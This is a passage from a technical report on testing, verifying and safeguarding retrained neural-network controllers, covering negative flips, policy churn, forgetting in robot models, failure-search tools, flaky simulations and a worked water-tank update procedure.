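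Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, remove the reversal with a stronger assumption. Whatever the old version's true failure rate, the assessor must be 95% confident that the new version is no worse. More clean miles with the old version then never reduce confidence in the new one. But even an unlimited clean record for the old version can't raise that confidence above 95% before the new version has driven. To reach 99%, the new version would still need 167 million clean miles of its own, compared with 242 million if judged alone.

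### How much credit a retrained controller could earn

The calculation depends mainly on the assessor's confidence that the update did no harm. If that confidence falls from 95% to 80%, below the 90% confidence that the engineering goal has been met, the old version's record no longer counts, and the 2021 formulas require at least 87 million clean miles from the new version.

Salako and colleagues would base the figure on how often similar changes have reduced reliability in the past. This is difficult for retraining. By the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, developers would need 59 harmless updates in a row to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 20 updates are harmful. They would also need to test each of the 59 enough to know it was harmless.

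The stronger assumption of 2022 is even harder to justify. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor to an existing system, after which the new system should fail only where the old one also failed. Retraining does not guarantee this, and every negative flip is a counterexample. They also warn that developers may change a vehicle to improve its performance without making it safer.

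Conservative methods are also easy to misapply. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) shows that the worst-case distribution for one question can give an optimistic answer to another. When incident records are too incomplete to show which kinds of failure occurred, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) recommends calculating the confidence for every possibility and using the lowest.

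Even a well-justified credit applies only to the overall failure rate. The new version in the 10,000-scenario example could legitimately qualify as no worse than the old one overall, but it would still fail at 30% of stopped school buses.

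## Experiments on how retraining changes behaviour

Researchers can measure regressions directly by training two versions of a network and comparing them case by case. They did this first with image classifiers, which are easier to compare than controllers because each photograph has one correct label and a wrong answer doesn't affect the next photograph. Experiments with game-playing programs and robots show how far the results apply to control.

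### Negative flips in image classifiers

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined negative flips and measured them in networks that sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They kept the test photographs fixed and changed the network's design, its training data or, in the simplest case, only the random starting weights for a second training run. Each outcome was a right or wrong label.

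| Update | Old error rate | New error rate | Photographs repaired | Photographs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same network, trained again | 30.2% | 30.3% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Larger network of the same family | 30.2% | 25.9% | 9.3% | 4.9% |
| Larger network of another design | 30.2% | 22.9% | 11.4% | 4.0% |
| Twice as many training photographs | 28.6% | 23.7% | 8.9% | 4.0% |

The last column gives the negative flips as a share of all test photographs, and the share repaired can be calculated from the other figures. Repeating the training left the error rate almost unchanged, yet 6.4% of the photographs went from correctly labelled to mislabelled. Yan and colleagues say that negative flips are often of the same order of magnitude as the gain in accuracy. The two can still differ by a factor of two. The larger network of the same family produced negative flips on 4.9% of the photographs for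 a net gain of 4.4 points, while the other design produced them on 4.0% for a gain of 7.4 points.

The two versions shared most of their mistakes. If their errors had been unrelated, about 21% of the photographs would have gone from correctly classified to misclassified when the training was repeated.

Negative flips still occurred when both versions started from the same pretrained network, at a rate of 7.8% on a second collection, of plant and animal photographs. Yan and colleagues also found negative flips among the photographs used for training, at a higher rate than in the test set. Adding a case to the training data therefore does not guarantee that the next version will handle it. The flips tended to occur where a separate measure of uncertainty was high, but the measure did not clearly distinguish them from other photographs, so engineers could not find them all by reviewing uncertain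 cases.

### The price of fewer flips

Yan and colleagues tried to reduce the flips with a method they call focal distillation. In ordinary distillation, developers train a new network partly to reproduce another network's outputs. That would also teach it the old version's mistakes, so focal distillation puts more weight on the cases that the old version got right. For each training photograph x, it adds this penalty to the usual training loss:

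[α + β · 1(old version correct on x)] · D(new output, old output)

Here D measures the distance between the two versions' outputs, and the expression 1(…) equals 1 if the old version was correct and 0 otherwise. With the preferred settings, α = 1 and β = 5, a photograph the old version got right counts six times as much as one it got wrong.

Retraining the same network with this method reduced flips from 6.4% to 2.4% and raised the new version's error rate by only 0.2 points. In an update that combined a larger network with more training data, the method reduced flips from 3.6% to 2.4% but raised the error rate from 23.8% to 27.9%, which cancelled about a third of the update's improvement. The method's weights also need careful tuning, because at β = 20 it produced more flips than ordinary training.

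Averaging the outputs of 16 separately trained networks worked better. When both versions were such averages, only 1.7% of the photographs flipped, and accuracy also improved. But each answer takes 16 times as much computation, which Yan and colleagues consider impractical for large systems.

### Robustness can regress too

An image classifier can label a photograph correctly but mislabel it after someone alters the pixels slightly. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) tested whether replacing a classifier introduces new failures of this kind. They took seven published image classifiers, treated one as the old version and another as its replacement, and compared them on the same 2,000 small images. For each version, an attack program tried to cause a wrong label by changing each pixel by at most 8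 out of 255 brightness levels. They counted a robustness flip if the attack failed against the old version but succeeded against the new one.

Even when the replacement model was more robust on average, roughly 2% to 6% of the images became vulnerable to attacks that the old model had resisted. In one update, ordinary errors fell from 14.7% to 12.9% and successful attacks from 41.6% to 40.7%, but 6.3% of the images became newly vulnerable.

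Angioni and colleagues then fine-tuned the replacement with Yan and colleagues' method. In that update, ordinary negative flips fell from 3.3% to 1.2%, but robustness flips rose from 6.3% to 26.1%. Counting only ordinary flips would have shown an improvement. The method was not designed to protect robustness, and fine-tuning on unaltered images may account for much of the loss. Angioni and colleagues' own method, designed to reduce both kinds of flip, avoided this loss, but it reduced robustness flips by an average of only 0.2 percentage points over ten updates.

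These updates replaced the whole network, including its design and training, so the figures do not isolate the effect of retraining. The attack program also looks for the worst possible change, so ordinary sensor noise would cause fewer failures. For a controller, the equivalent test would rerun each stored case with slightly altered sensor readings and check whether the new version tolerates less error than the old one.

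### Equal scores, different networks

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) examined how networks that score equally well on held-out data behave when conditions change. Held-out data comes from the same source as the training data but is not used in training. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many such networks. Developers then cannot use the score to tell the networks apart, and chance determines which one they get.

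They trained 50 image classifiers with the same design, data and settings, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training. They then tested all 50 on ordinary photographs and on stress tests of altered or unusual ones, again scoring each label as right or wrong.

| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
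| Objects in varied settings | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The networks varied about 24 times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. A network's score on ordinary photographs did little to predict its score on the altered ones. In the test with varied settings, the average accuracy hardly varied, but the individual answers did. Two networks gave different labels for 51% of these photographs, compared with 25% for ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

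D'Amour and colleagues also fine-tuned ten networks to detect eye disease, again changing only the random seed. Performance varied more between the networks on images from a camera type that had not appeared in training than on images from familiar types. Two networks that were almost equally reliable on four familiar camera types differed clearly in reliability on the fifth, unfamiliar type.

One version's pass on a stress test is therefore weak evidence that the next version will pass, even if nobody deliberately changed anything. However, D'Amour and colleagues took their examples from vision, medicine, language and genomics, and none of the systems they tested acts in a closed loop.

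### How often a preferred action changes

In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied programs that learn to play Atari video games by reinforcement learning. In each program, a network estimates the future reward of each available action, and the program normally takes the action with the highest estimate. They compared each network with a copy from one training update earlier, before a single small adjustment of the weights, on the same stored game situations. They measured whether the action changed, regardless of any effect on the game.

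One training update changed the preferred action in about 9% of situations for one game-playing program and 6% for another. The first program calculated each update from only 32 stored moments of play, so most of the changes must have occurred in situations the update did not use. Practitioners had expected much slower change. When Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 of them how many updates it would take to change 10% of the preferred actions, the median answer was 1,000.

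The preferred actions kept changing after training had stopped improving the results. In the game Pong, each training update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of situations once the score was stable.

To find out why updates changed a program's choice of action, Schaul and colleagues trained a program normally and then changed one part of the training process at a time. Keeping the training data fixed made little difference. Letting only the last, linear layer learn sharply reduced the changes, which suggests that they arise because adjusting a deep network can affect its output in every situation. A training method that widened the gap between the estimated values of the best and second-best actions also reduced the changes, so many of them were probably between actions with nearly equal estimates.

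*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* provides strong evidence that training on a few situations alters behaviour in others, but its percentages may not apply to most controllers. The games in its experiments offer at most 18 actions, whereas a valve or steering controller outputs a number that can change by a tiny amount. The percentages may also differ for controllers trained by imitation, which is similar to learning from labelled examples. In a preliminary test, Schaul and colleagues found no large churn in a network that learned to recognise handwritten digits from such examples.

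Many reinforcement learners for continuous control use one network to estimate rewards and another to choose actions. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how unintended changes in each network contribute to changes in the other.

### Robots that forget earlier tasks

Robot experiments measure failed runs instead of changed outputs. Many recent ones use vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers often fine-tune these models on new tasks, and the models may then lose the ability to do old ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

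In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation*, Garg, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated two-armed robot on ten tasks, such as hammering a block and opening a microwave. They then fine-tuned it on two block-stacking tasks, using the same robot, cameras and simulator, and tested each task from 50 starting arrangements.

| Version | Success on ten old tasks | Success on two new tasks |
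|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 90.8% | Not tested |
| Fine-tuned on the new tasks only | 16.6% | 93% |
| Same, but training only a small set of added weights | 28.0% | 87% |
| New tasks plus the old version's own runs on old tasks | 70.6% | 98% |
| New tasks plus the original data for old tasks | 85.6% | 97% |

After plain fine-tuning, the robot failed every run of six old tasks. If both versions started from the same arrangements, at least 74% of all old-task runs went from success to failure (negative flips), because the success rate could not have fallen that far otherwise.

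The fourth row shows Garg and colleagues' remedy, a form of rehearsal. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the old version performing each old task ten times and mixed these recordings into the new training data. This restored much of the lost performance on average, but losses on some tasks remained large. Success at picking up two bottles still fell from 98% to 48%, and performance on all ten old tasks ended below its original level.

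Other studies also found that training only on new tasks makes models worse at earlier ones. *Towards Human-like Physical Intelligence* (2026) reports that after a robot model had learned ten simulated tasks one after another, its success rates had dropped by an average of 76.8 points from their earlier peaks. That average appears to include the last task, which the model had no chance to forget. Without it, the average would be about 85 points. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) also found severe forgetting with demonstrations from real robots, but it cites earlier work in which models avoided forgetting when trained by reinforcement learning on their own trials.

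*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) is consistent with these results despite its title, because the resistance depends on rehearsal, which means including old examples when training on new tasks. Two large pretrained models learned ten tasks in a fixed order. When the training data included 20% of the examples from each earlier task, their success on old tasks fell by less than three points on average, compared with 13 to 25 points for three small networks trained from scratch. Without old examples, the large models lost about 70 and 75 points on one group of tasks. The paper also found that a little extra training could quickly restore skills that seemed lost, which helps if a developer notices the loss before release but not if the robot is already in use.

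### Skills missing from the list

Rehearsal requires a list of what the robot should remember, and Garg and colleagues tested what happens to skills that are not on it. They fine-tuned two versions of a model for a real two-armed robot. Version A learned every listed task from human demonstrations. Version B learned only cube pickup from human demonstrations, and learned the other listed tasks from the original model's clumsy attempts.

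Version A did slightly better than version B on most of the listed tasks and much better at putting laundry in a basket, with 90% success against 40%. The researchers then asked both versions to push objects and to pour things out or turn them over, which neither version's training data included. Six people who didn't know which version they were watching judged that version A attempted the requested push in 38% of runs and version B in 82%. For pouring or turning over, the figures were 43% and 94%.

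The version that had lost more of its other skills would therefore have scored higher on a regression suite made from the training tasks. The experiment used only one robot and 20 scenes per skill, but the differences are large, and it directly compares tested with untested behaviour.

In another experiment, Garg and colleagues turned the simulated robot's head camera to point straight down and reran the original ten tasks without changing the weights. Average success fell from 90.8% to 51.6%. Success at hammering fell only from 94% to 80%, but success at placing shoes fell from 76% to 6%, so retesting only hammering would have badly underestimated the damage.

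### From a wrong label to a failed run

A changed action in a controller may be harmless, whereas a negative flip in a classifier is always a failure. Schaul and colleagues give examples from games in which steering has no effect while a character is falling, or moving up and then left leads to the same place as moving left and then up. This helps explain how the Pong player could keep changing its preferred actions without losing points.

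Small differences in a controller's behaviour may build up over many steps until a run fails. *Moments Matter* (2026) points out that two controllers for continuous movement can earn the same average reward and still behave differently. It studies the range of results a controller might produce after one more training update. If that range has a long lower tail, some updates will ruin a controller that currently works. The paper's training method favours weights that keep the range narrow. For a simulated two-legged walker, it narrowed the range by up to 75% without reducing the average reward.

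Flip rates from classifiers cannot be converted into failure rates for controllers. When Yan and colleagues repeated their training, the new version misclassified 9% of the photographs that the old one had labelled correctly. Guan and Li's retrained driving controller was unsafe on 41% of the drives that had been safe before. The closed loop may explain part of this gap, but Guan and Li also changed what the controller trained on, whereas Yan and colleagues only repeated the training. A fairer comparison would be to retrain a driving controller, changing only the random seed, and compare the two versions drive by drive.

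The study of pretrained robot models gives a hint of what such a comparison might show. One small network completed 54% of its tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points, presumably across random seeds. On the same tasks, one of the large pretrained models completed 97.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Randomness in training can evidently change a controller's success rate a lot, but pretraining may greatly reduce this effect.

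The 2026 robot studies confirm the early finding that an update can damage behaviour outside its own training data. They mostly report the success rate for each task, not which runs changed from success to failure, so they don't confirm the early flip rates.

### Regressions that are only noise

Counting flips is also harder for robot models than for image classifiers. A classifier normally gives the same answer each time it sees the same photograph, but many robot models choose their movements partly at random. *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026) repeated a 210-run evaluation on the same weights and found a non-negligible difference in the score. This affected the paper's main result. Its method lost no task in any of three training runs when evaluations were pooled, but appeared to lose one when single evaluations were used.

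If a robot fails at random in 10% of runs and engineers test it twice on the same cases, about 9% of the cases will pass the first time and fail the second (negative flips), even though the robot has not changed. A new version that shows 9% negative flips against the old one may therefore have no regression. To check, engineers can run the old version twice and use the flips between those runs as a baseline. They can also repeat each suspicious case many times with both versions to distinguish chance failures from situations that the new version can no longer handle.

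## Experiments on finding failures in a new version

Every later version of the controller must be able to run the cases in a regression suite from the beginning, so engineers store starting conditions instead of recordings. For the water tank, a case might consist of a starting level, an hour of water demand and a seed for the simulator's random numbers.

Engineers can write test cases by hand or take them from incidents. Researchers have also built programs that search for conditions under which a controller fails.

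### Searching whole runs with STARLA

Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, present a search program called STARLA. It uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the most promising candidates. Each candidate is a whole run, meaning a sequence of situations and the actions the controller took in them. The program tests controllers that, like Schaul and colleagues' game players, choose actions by their estimated future reward. It works as follows:

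1. It runs the controller from 1,500 random starting points.
2. It groups similar situations. Two situations belong to the same group if the controller's reward estimates for every action are nearly the same in both.
3. It trains a predictor on these runs and some from the controller's training. The predictor estimates how likely a run is to fail from the groups of situations that appear in it.
4. It favours runs with a low total reward, a high predicted chance of failure, or actions that the controller only narrowly preferred to the next best.
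5. It cuts two runs at situations from the same group and joins the start of one to the end of the other. It also alters single situations slightly and lets the controller continue from there.
6. After at most ten rounds, it executes the resulting runs with the controller and keeps those that are valid and really fail.

Joining two runs requires no simulation, so the program can consider many more runs than it executes.

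Zolfagharian and colleagues tested STARLA on two small simulated tasks. In Cart-Pole, the controller pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole, and a run fails if the cart leaves the track. In Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine must build up momentum to climb the hill on the right, and a run fails if the car crosses the left border. The predictor classified 97% of Cart-Pole runs and 99% of Mountain Car runs correctly.

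| Task | Runs executed | Failures found by STARLA | Failures found by random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 |
| Cart-Pole, counting the initial random runs | 6,941 | 2,861 | 2,291 |
| Mountain Car | 2,948 | 466 | 390 |
| Mountain Car, counting the initial random runs | 4,448 | 657 | 591 |

The gains range from 11% to 32%. However, a third of the random Cart-Pole runs failed, so the experiment does not show how well STARLA would find rare failures in a good controller. Some of the failures STARLA found also depended on the researchers changing what the controller observed. When the controller departed from the planned run, they replaced its observation with the similar situation from the plan. They argue that real sensors are imperfect too.

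STARLA can also describe the failures it finds. In one group of Cart-Pole failures, the cart was near the right edge while the pole leaned far to the right, so the controller had to drive off the track to catch the pole. Engineers can use such a description to generate similar cases for the next version. They should write the description in terms of positions and angles, because STARLA's groups depend on the old version's reward estimates and may change after retraining.

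### Many failures or many kinds of failure

Many failures may have the same cause. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) therefore used two methods that search for varied behaviour. MAP-Elites divides the possible behaviours into a grid and keeps the case with the lowest reward in each cell. For a simulated spacecraft, the grid divided behaviour by where the craft first touched the ground and how fast it was descending. Novelty Search ignores the reward and looks for unfamiliar behaviour.

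The researchers compared both methods with random testing and with MDPFuzz, an existing tool that alters starting conditions and favours those that lead to unfamiliar sequences of situations. They gave each method 5,000 tests per task and repeated every experiment ten times.

On the spacecraft task, the two methods found up to 206% and 152% more failures than random testing, while MDPFuzz did no better than random testing. The failures from MAP-Elites also filled 189% more cells of the grid. Results were weaker on the other tasks. For a walking robot, MAP-Elites found 30% more failures than random testing and Novelty Search found 56% more, but neither clearly found more kinds of failure. In a simple taxi game, MAP-Elites found at most 12% more failures than random testing, and Novelty Search found 23% fewer.

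How varied the failures look also depends on what engineers measure. Compared with random testing, the spacecraft's failures covered more kinds of landing, but its final positions were up to 30% less spread out. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the craft touched down in many places and then hit the same edge of the landscape. Engineers who sorted these failures only by final position might have stored one case and discarded the rest.

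### Cases that stay useful for other versions

In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) examined whether test cases that make one controller fail also expose weaknesses in others. They trained more than 100 controllers for each of four simplified Atari games and used MDPFuzz to find cases where the best one failed. They then ran these cases on 20 other strong controllers and counted a failure if the game ended within ten steps.

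| Game | Average failure rate of the 20 other controllers | Cases that at least one controller was known to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 42% | 74% |
| Breakout | 24% | 63% |
| Seaquest | 50% | 89% |
| Space Invaders | 88% | 38% |

In Breakout, another controller would pass about three-quarters of these cases even if nobody had tried to repair the weakness, so a pass is weak evidence of a repair. In Space Invaders, Betten and colleagues suspect that many of the cases without a known solution are impossible for any controller to pass, which would make those cases useless for testing an update.

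Their own method runs each candidate case on 15 controllers. It discards cases that all 15 fail, scores the rest by the share of controllers that fail them, and keeps the hardest case in each cell of a behaviour grid. This raised the failure rate of the 20 other controllers by roughly 5 to 17 percentage points, depending on the game. Each additional controller required the same amount of extra computation but increased the suite's difficulty by less than the one before.

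The experiment compared separately trained controllers, not successive versions of one controller. Its method also favours hard cases, which are not always the best for finding regressions, because a case that the old version already fails cannot become a negative flip. To build a regression suite, engineers could retrain the controller several times with different random seeds and store the cases that the version in use passes but several of the retrained copies fail. Betten and colleagues did not test this.

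### Predicting failures with DreamTest

Simulating a run can take tens of seconds, so engineers may want to estimate which cases will fail before they run them. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes these estimates with a world model, a network that predicts how a situation will develop. The model learns from the log of the controller's training, which records every observation and action. It predicts the next observation, the controller's next action, whether the run will end, and whether it will end in failure.

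Given new starting conditions c, DreamTest plays out K possible runs inside this model and calculates a score:

s(c) = average over the K runs of Σₜ P(run ends at step t) × P(failure if it ends at step t)

It then sends the cases that it predicts will fail to the real simulator, which decides whether they do.

Xu and colleagues tested DreamTest on a parking task, a humanoid robot that has to stay upright, and DonkeyCar, a simulated car that steers from camera images. They compared it with five predictors that use only the starting conditions. Each method could submit 50 cases to the simulator, and a failure counted only if it was not already in the training log. The table gives averages over ten repetitions, with each method using its best search procedure.

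| Task | New failures, DreamTest | New failures, best other predictor | New failures, random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 14.5 | 11.2 | 0.5 |
| Humanoid | 21.5 | 17.6 | At most 4 |
| DonkeyCar | 12.2 | 6.8 | Fewer than 1 |

For the humanoid, DreamTest did not differ statistically significantly from the best other predictor. When Xu and colleagues predicted failures directly from the model's summary of the starting conditions, without playing out the runs, accuracy fell by more than half for DonkeyCar but hardly changed for the humanoid. They think the humanoid differs because its starting pose largely determines whether it falls.

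These gains over random testing are much larger than STARLA's, probably in part because random testing rarely finds anything when failures are uncommon. However, the world model imitates the old version's actions, so engineers would need to retrain it on data from the new version after an update. Xu and colleagues plan to replace the imitation with the real controller, which should reduce this problem.

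### How stored failures go out of date

Xu and colleagues also found that earlier evaluations had treated results recorded during training as the correct labels for the finished controller. They reran the cases with the finished controller and compared the results.

| Task | Cases rerun | Recorded failures that now passed | Recorded passes that now failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4,547 | 71 | 20 |
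| Humanoid | 10,658 | 439 | 406 |
| DonkeyCar | 5,162 | 227 | 291 |

Only 2.0%, 7.9% and 10.0% of all labels changed, but most cases had originally passed. Judging by the recorded failure rates, about 60% of the old failures now passed in the parking and humanoid tasks, and nearly 40% in DonkeyCar. Roughly 30%, 57% and 44% of the finished controllers' failures were in cases that the log listed as passes, so rerunning only the recorded failures would have missed them.

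Some labels probably changed by chance, because a controller tries random actions during training and the researchers reran each case only once. Even so, engineers should relabel every stored case for both versions before looking for negative flips.

The other flaw is that searches that start from known failures can return mostly copies of them. On DonkeyCar, DreamTest with a genetic algorithm produced an average of 36.8 failures in 50 tests, but 33.0 were exact copies of failures in the log. The other 3.8 covered only 1.1 kinds of failure on average. When DreamTest instead ranked a new pool of random cases, it found 12.2 new failures of 4.8 kinds. Replaying a known failure is a sensible way to check a repair, but engineers should count the result separately from new failures.

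### Training on failed tests

Zolfagharian and colleagues suggest retraining a controller on the failures that STARLA finds, and Xu and colleagues expect such retraining to work better when the failures are more varied. Neither group tested this, but when Guan and Li retrained a driving controller on its failures, the retraining caused new failures in far more drives than it fixed.

A controller trained on a stored failure may later pass that case without having learned to handle similar ones. Developers therefore need to set some failures aside for testing before training begins. They should also keep near copies in the same set, because testing on a road that differs from a training road by only a slight bend adds little. Cases used for training still belong in the regression suite, since Yan and colleagues found negative flips even among training photographs.

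### Comparing two versions on hardware

Tests on a real robot are slow because someone has to reset the scene after each trial, so engineers might want to stop testing as soon as one version looks better. If they apply an ordinary significance test after every trial and stop at the first positive result, their chance of declaring a difference that does not exist will be higher than the test's stated error rate.

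In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) developed a sequential test called STEP that avoids this. Before testing, engineers choose the maximum number of trials and the permitted chance of a false conclusion. STEP spreads this chance evenly over the trials, so a limit of 5% over 50 trials allows an additional 0.1 percentage points at each one. After each pair of trials, the engineers look up the two success counts in a precomputed table, which shows whether to choose the old version, choose the new one or continue testing.

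| Comparison | Success rates | Trials per side before a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, real robot | 56% and 92% | 19 |
| Placing a carrot, real robot, one model in two settings | 59% and 68% | None after 100 |
| Placing a carrot, real robot, two models | 68% and 76% | None after 100 |
| Placing a spoon, simulation | 8% and 39% | 36 |
| Placing an aubergine, simulation | 40% and 56% | 131 |
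| Stacking cubes, simulation | 0% and 3% | 225 |

The towel comparison is the most relevant to updates because both versions came from one training run, and the better one had trained for longer. The full evaluation used 50 trials of each version, so STEP would have saved 31. But these trials repeated only five starting arrangements, so the result may not hold for other arrangements.

Snyder and colleagues estimate that the carrot comparisons would need a maximum of about 500 trials per side to reach a decision. They warn that an undecided test does not show that two versions are equally good. If engineers released every new version that the test had not shown to be worse, they would let many moderate regressions through.

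Rare failures are even harder to compare. By a standard formula, engineers need more than 2,000 trials of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.5%. Hardware trials can reveal a large drop in performance, but engineers must look for increases in rare failures mainly in simulation.

### Simulators that change their verdict

A test is flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails although nobody has changed anything. In theory, a simulator that starts from the same random seed should repeat a run exactly. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists several reasons it may not, including the physics engine, rounding in calculations, the order in which the computer handles events, and delays in messages between programs. In a closed loop, a command that arrives slightly late can change the rest of the run.

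*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that between 1% and 5% of the simulated driving tests in its experiments were flaky, depending on the definition of failure. At that rate, a suite of 10,000 scenarios would have 100 to 500 flaky tests, which could easily hide a regression like the one in the earlier statistical example, where the update broke only 60 scenarios. *SensoDat* (2024), a collection of simulated driving data, notes that flaky tests can also stop an automated release process without revealing a fault in the system.

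The 2022 experiments discarded their flaky tests. This makes a dataset cleaner, but it is risky for a regression suite because a flaky test may be one the controller barely passes. Engineers can instead repeat the test with both versions, as they would for a robot that acts partly at random. If the old version passes ten times out of ten and the new one passes five, the probability of a gap at least this large in the old version's favour arising by chance is 1.6%. If the new version passes eight times, that probability is 24%, and the engineers need more runs.

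Different simulators can also give different results for the same case. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes digital siblings, a method that runs tests on two simulators and prioritizes cases where the results agree. Agreement makes a result more credible, unless both simulators share a wrong assumption. Engineers should also investigate disagreements, since the controller may be sensitive to a detail that one simulator gets wrong.

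### A worked update procedure

Suppose the tank's developers want to fine-tune the controller on nights when the water level swung too widely. They have a simulator and 1,000 stored cases, each lasting an hour. Their oracle requires the level to stay between 3 and 5 metres, because the plant has lost the calculation behind the 4.0-metre minimum. They could proceed as follows, with invented results:

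1. **Set tests aside.** The developers label all the stored cases again with the old version, which fails 100. They use 70 of these failures for training and hold back 30, keeping near copies together. They also draw 3,000 new cases at random from the expected operating conditions and do not run them yet.
2. **Replay the stored cases.** After training, they run the new version on every stored case except the 30. It fails 14 of the 900 that the old version passed. They repeat these 14 cases ten times with both versions. Nine fail nearly every time with the new version and never with the old, so they are regressions. The other five fail occasionally with both.
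3. **Repair the regressions.** The developers retrain with examples of the old version handling similar cases, then repeat the replay. This time they find no regressions.
4. **Search for new failures.** They run 5,000 new cases, half from random starting conditions and half from altered versions of stored failures. They sort the results by the lowest water level and the largest change in pump speed, and ignore exact copies of stored cases. They also run back-to-back tests on these cases and inspect the largest differences. The new version fails 40 cases, of which the old one passes 25. The developers repair these regressions and repeat the replay and the search. For the 15 cases that both versions fail, an engineer checks whether any controller could have succeeded.
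5. **Run the held-back tests.** Once the search finds no more regressions, the developers run the 30 failures and the 3,000 random cases. If all the random cases pass, the 3/n rule limits the failure rate under the expected conditions to about 0.1%. If some fail and the developers retrain, they move the cases they have used into the stored suite and draw new ones.
6. **Compare the versions on a test rig.** They use a sequential test with a maximum of 50 trials per version, which can reveal only a large loss of performance.
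7. **Update the suite.** They store each regression with its random seed, the simulator version and the results for both controllers. At the next update, they label all the cases again.

This procedure would still miss several kinds of failure, including two from the earlier tank examples. The oracle allows the nightly dip to 3.5 metres, and no test includes a frozen level sensor unless someone has added sensor faults to the case description.

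The tests can also miss a slow drift. If the level rises by one centimetre an hour from 4.5 metres, the controller passes each one-hour test, but the level exceeds the upper mark after about 50 hours. A fault that affects one in 100,000 of the searched conditions has only about a 5% chance of appearing in 5,000 random runs. A guided search may do better if nearby cases show signs of the fault, such as a falling level, but a timing fault like those at Turkey Point may show no such signs. If the simulator assumes that the pump responds faster than it really does, even the 3,000 held-back cases contain the same error, and only the trials on the rig could expose it.

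## Proofs, repairs and runtime safeguards for updated controllers

A search can run thousands of cases and still miss the one that fails. Formal verification covers every case in a chosen range at once, by mathematical proof. Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, write the goal as

∀z ∈ I: N(z) ⊨ ψ

where I is a region of inputs, N is the network and ψ is a property. In words, for every input z in the region, the network's output has the property.

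### How a verifier splits cases

Suppose a very small network sets the tank's pump speed y, in litres a second, from the water level h, in metres:

y = 20 + 20 · max(0, 4 − h) − 20 · max(0, 3.5 − h)

Each max(0, …) is a ReLU, a common type of neuron that outputs zero when its input is negative. The pump speeds up from 20 to 30 litres a second as the level falls from 4 to 3.5 metres, and stays at 30 below that. The engineers want to prove that y does not exceed 32 at any level from 3 to 5 metres.

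A verifier starts with a quick estimate that treats the neurons separately. The first neuron outputs at most 1 and the second at least 0, so y is at most 40. That is too high to prove the property, but it combines values that can't occur together, because the first neuron reaches 1 only at 3 metres, where the second outputs 0.5. The verifier therefore splits the problem at the point where the second neuron switches on:

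- **Level below 3.5 metres.** Both neurons are active, and the formula simplifies to y = 20 + 20(4 − h) − 20(3.5 − h) = 30.
- **Level of 3.5 metres or more.** The second neuron outputs 0 and the first at most 0.5, so y is at most 30.

The two cases cover the whole range, so the property is proved. At worst, a network with n such neurons needs 2ⁿ cases, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Practical verifiers use rules of thumb to choose which neuron to split on, and they stop splitting a case as soon as the quick estimate is good enough.

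### Starting from the old proof

Suppose an update changes the first 20 · max to 21 · max. The old proof does not apply to the new network, but the same split still works because the highest speeds in the two cases are now 31 and 30.5, both below 32. A verifier that starts from the stored split can skip the failed first estimate, so it makes two calculations instead of three.

Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, built a tool called IVAN that reuses old proofs for larger networks. It stores the tree of splits from the old proof, removes splits that helped little, and prioritizes neurons whose splits helped most. In a worked example with four neurons, this reduced the number of calculations from nine to three. Because IVAN checks every remaining case against the new weights, an outdated tree can slow verification but cannot lead to a false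 proof.

The table shows how many times faster IVAN was than a verifier starting from scratch. The first two updates rounded the weights to 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which developers do to make networks run faster. The other three changed every weight at random. A figure below 1 means reusing the old proof was slower.

| Network | Neurons | 16-bit | 8-bit | 2% change | 5% change | 10% change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
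| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 | 9.5 | 3.1 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Handwritten digits | 512 | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional | 9,508 | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
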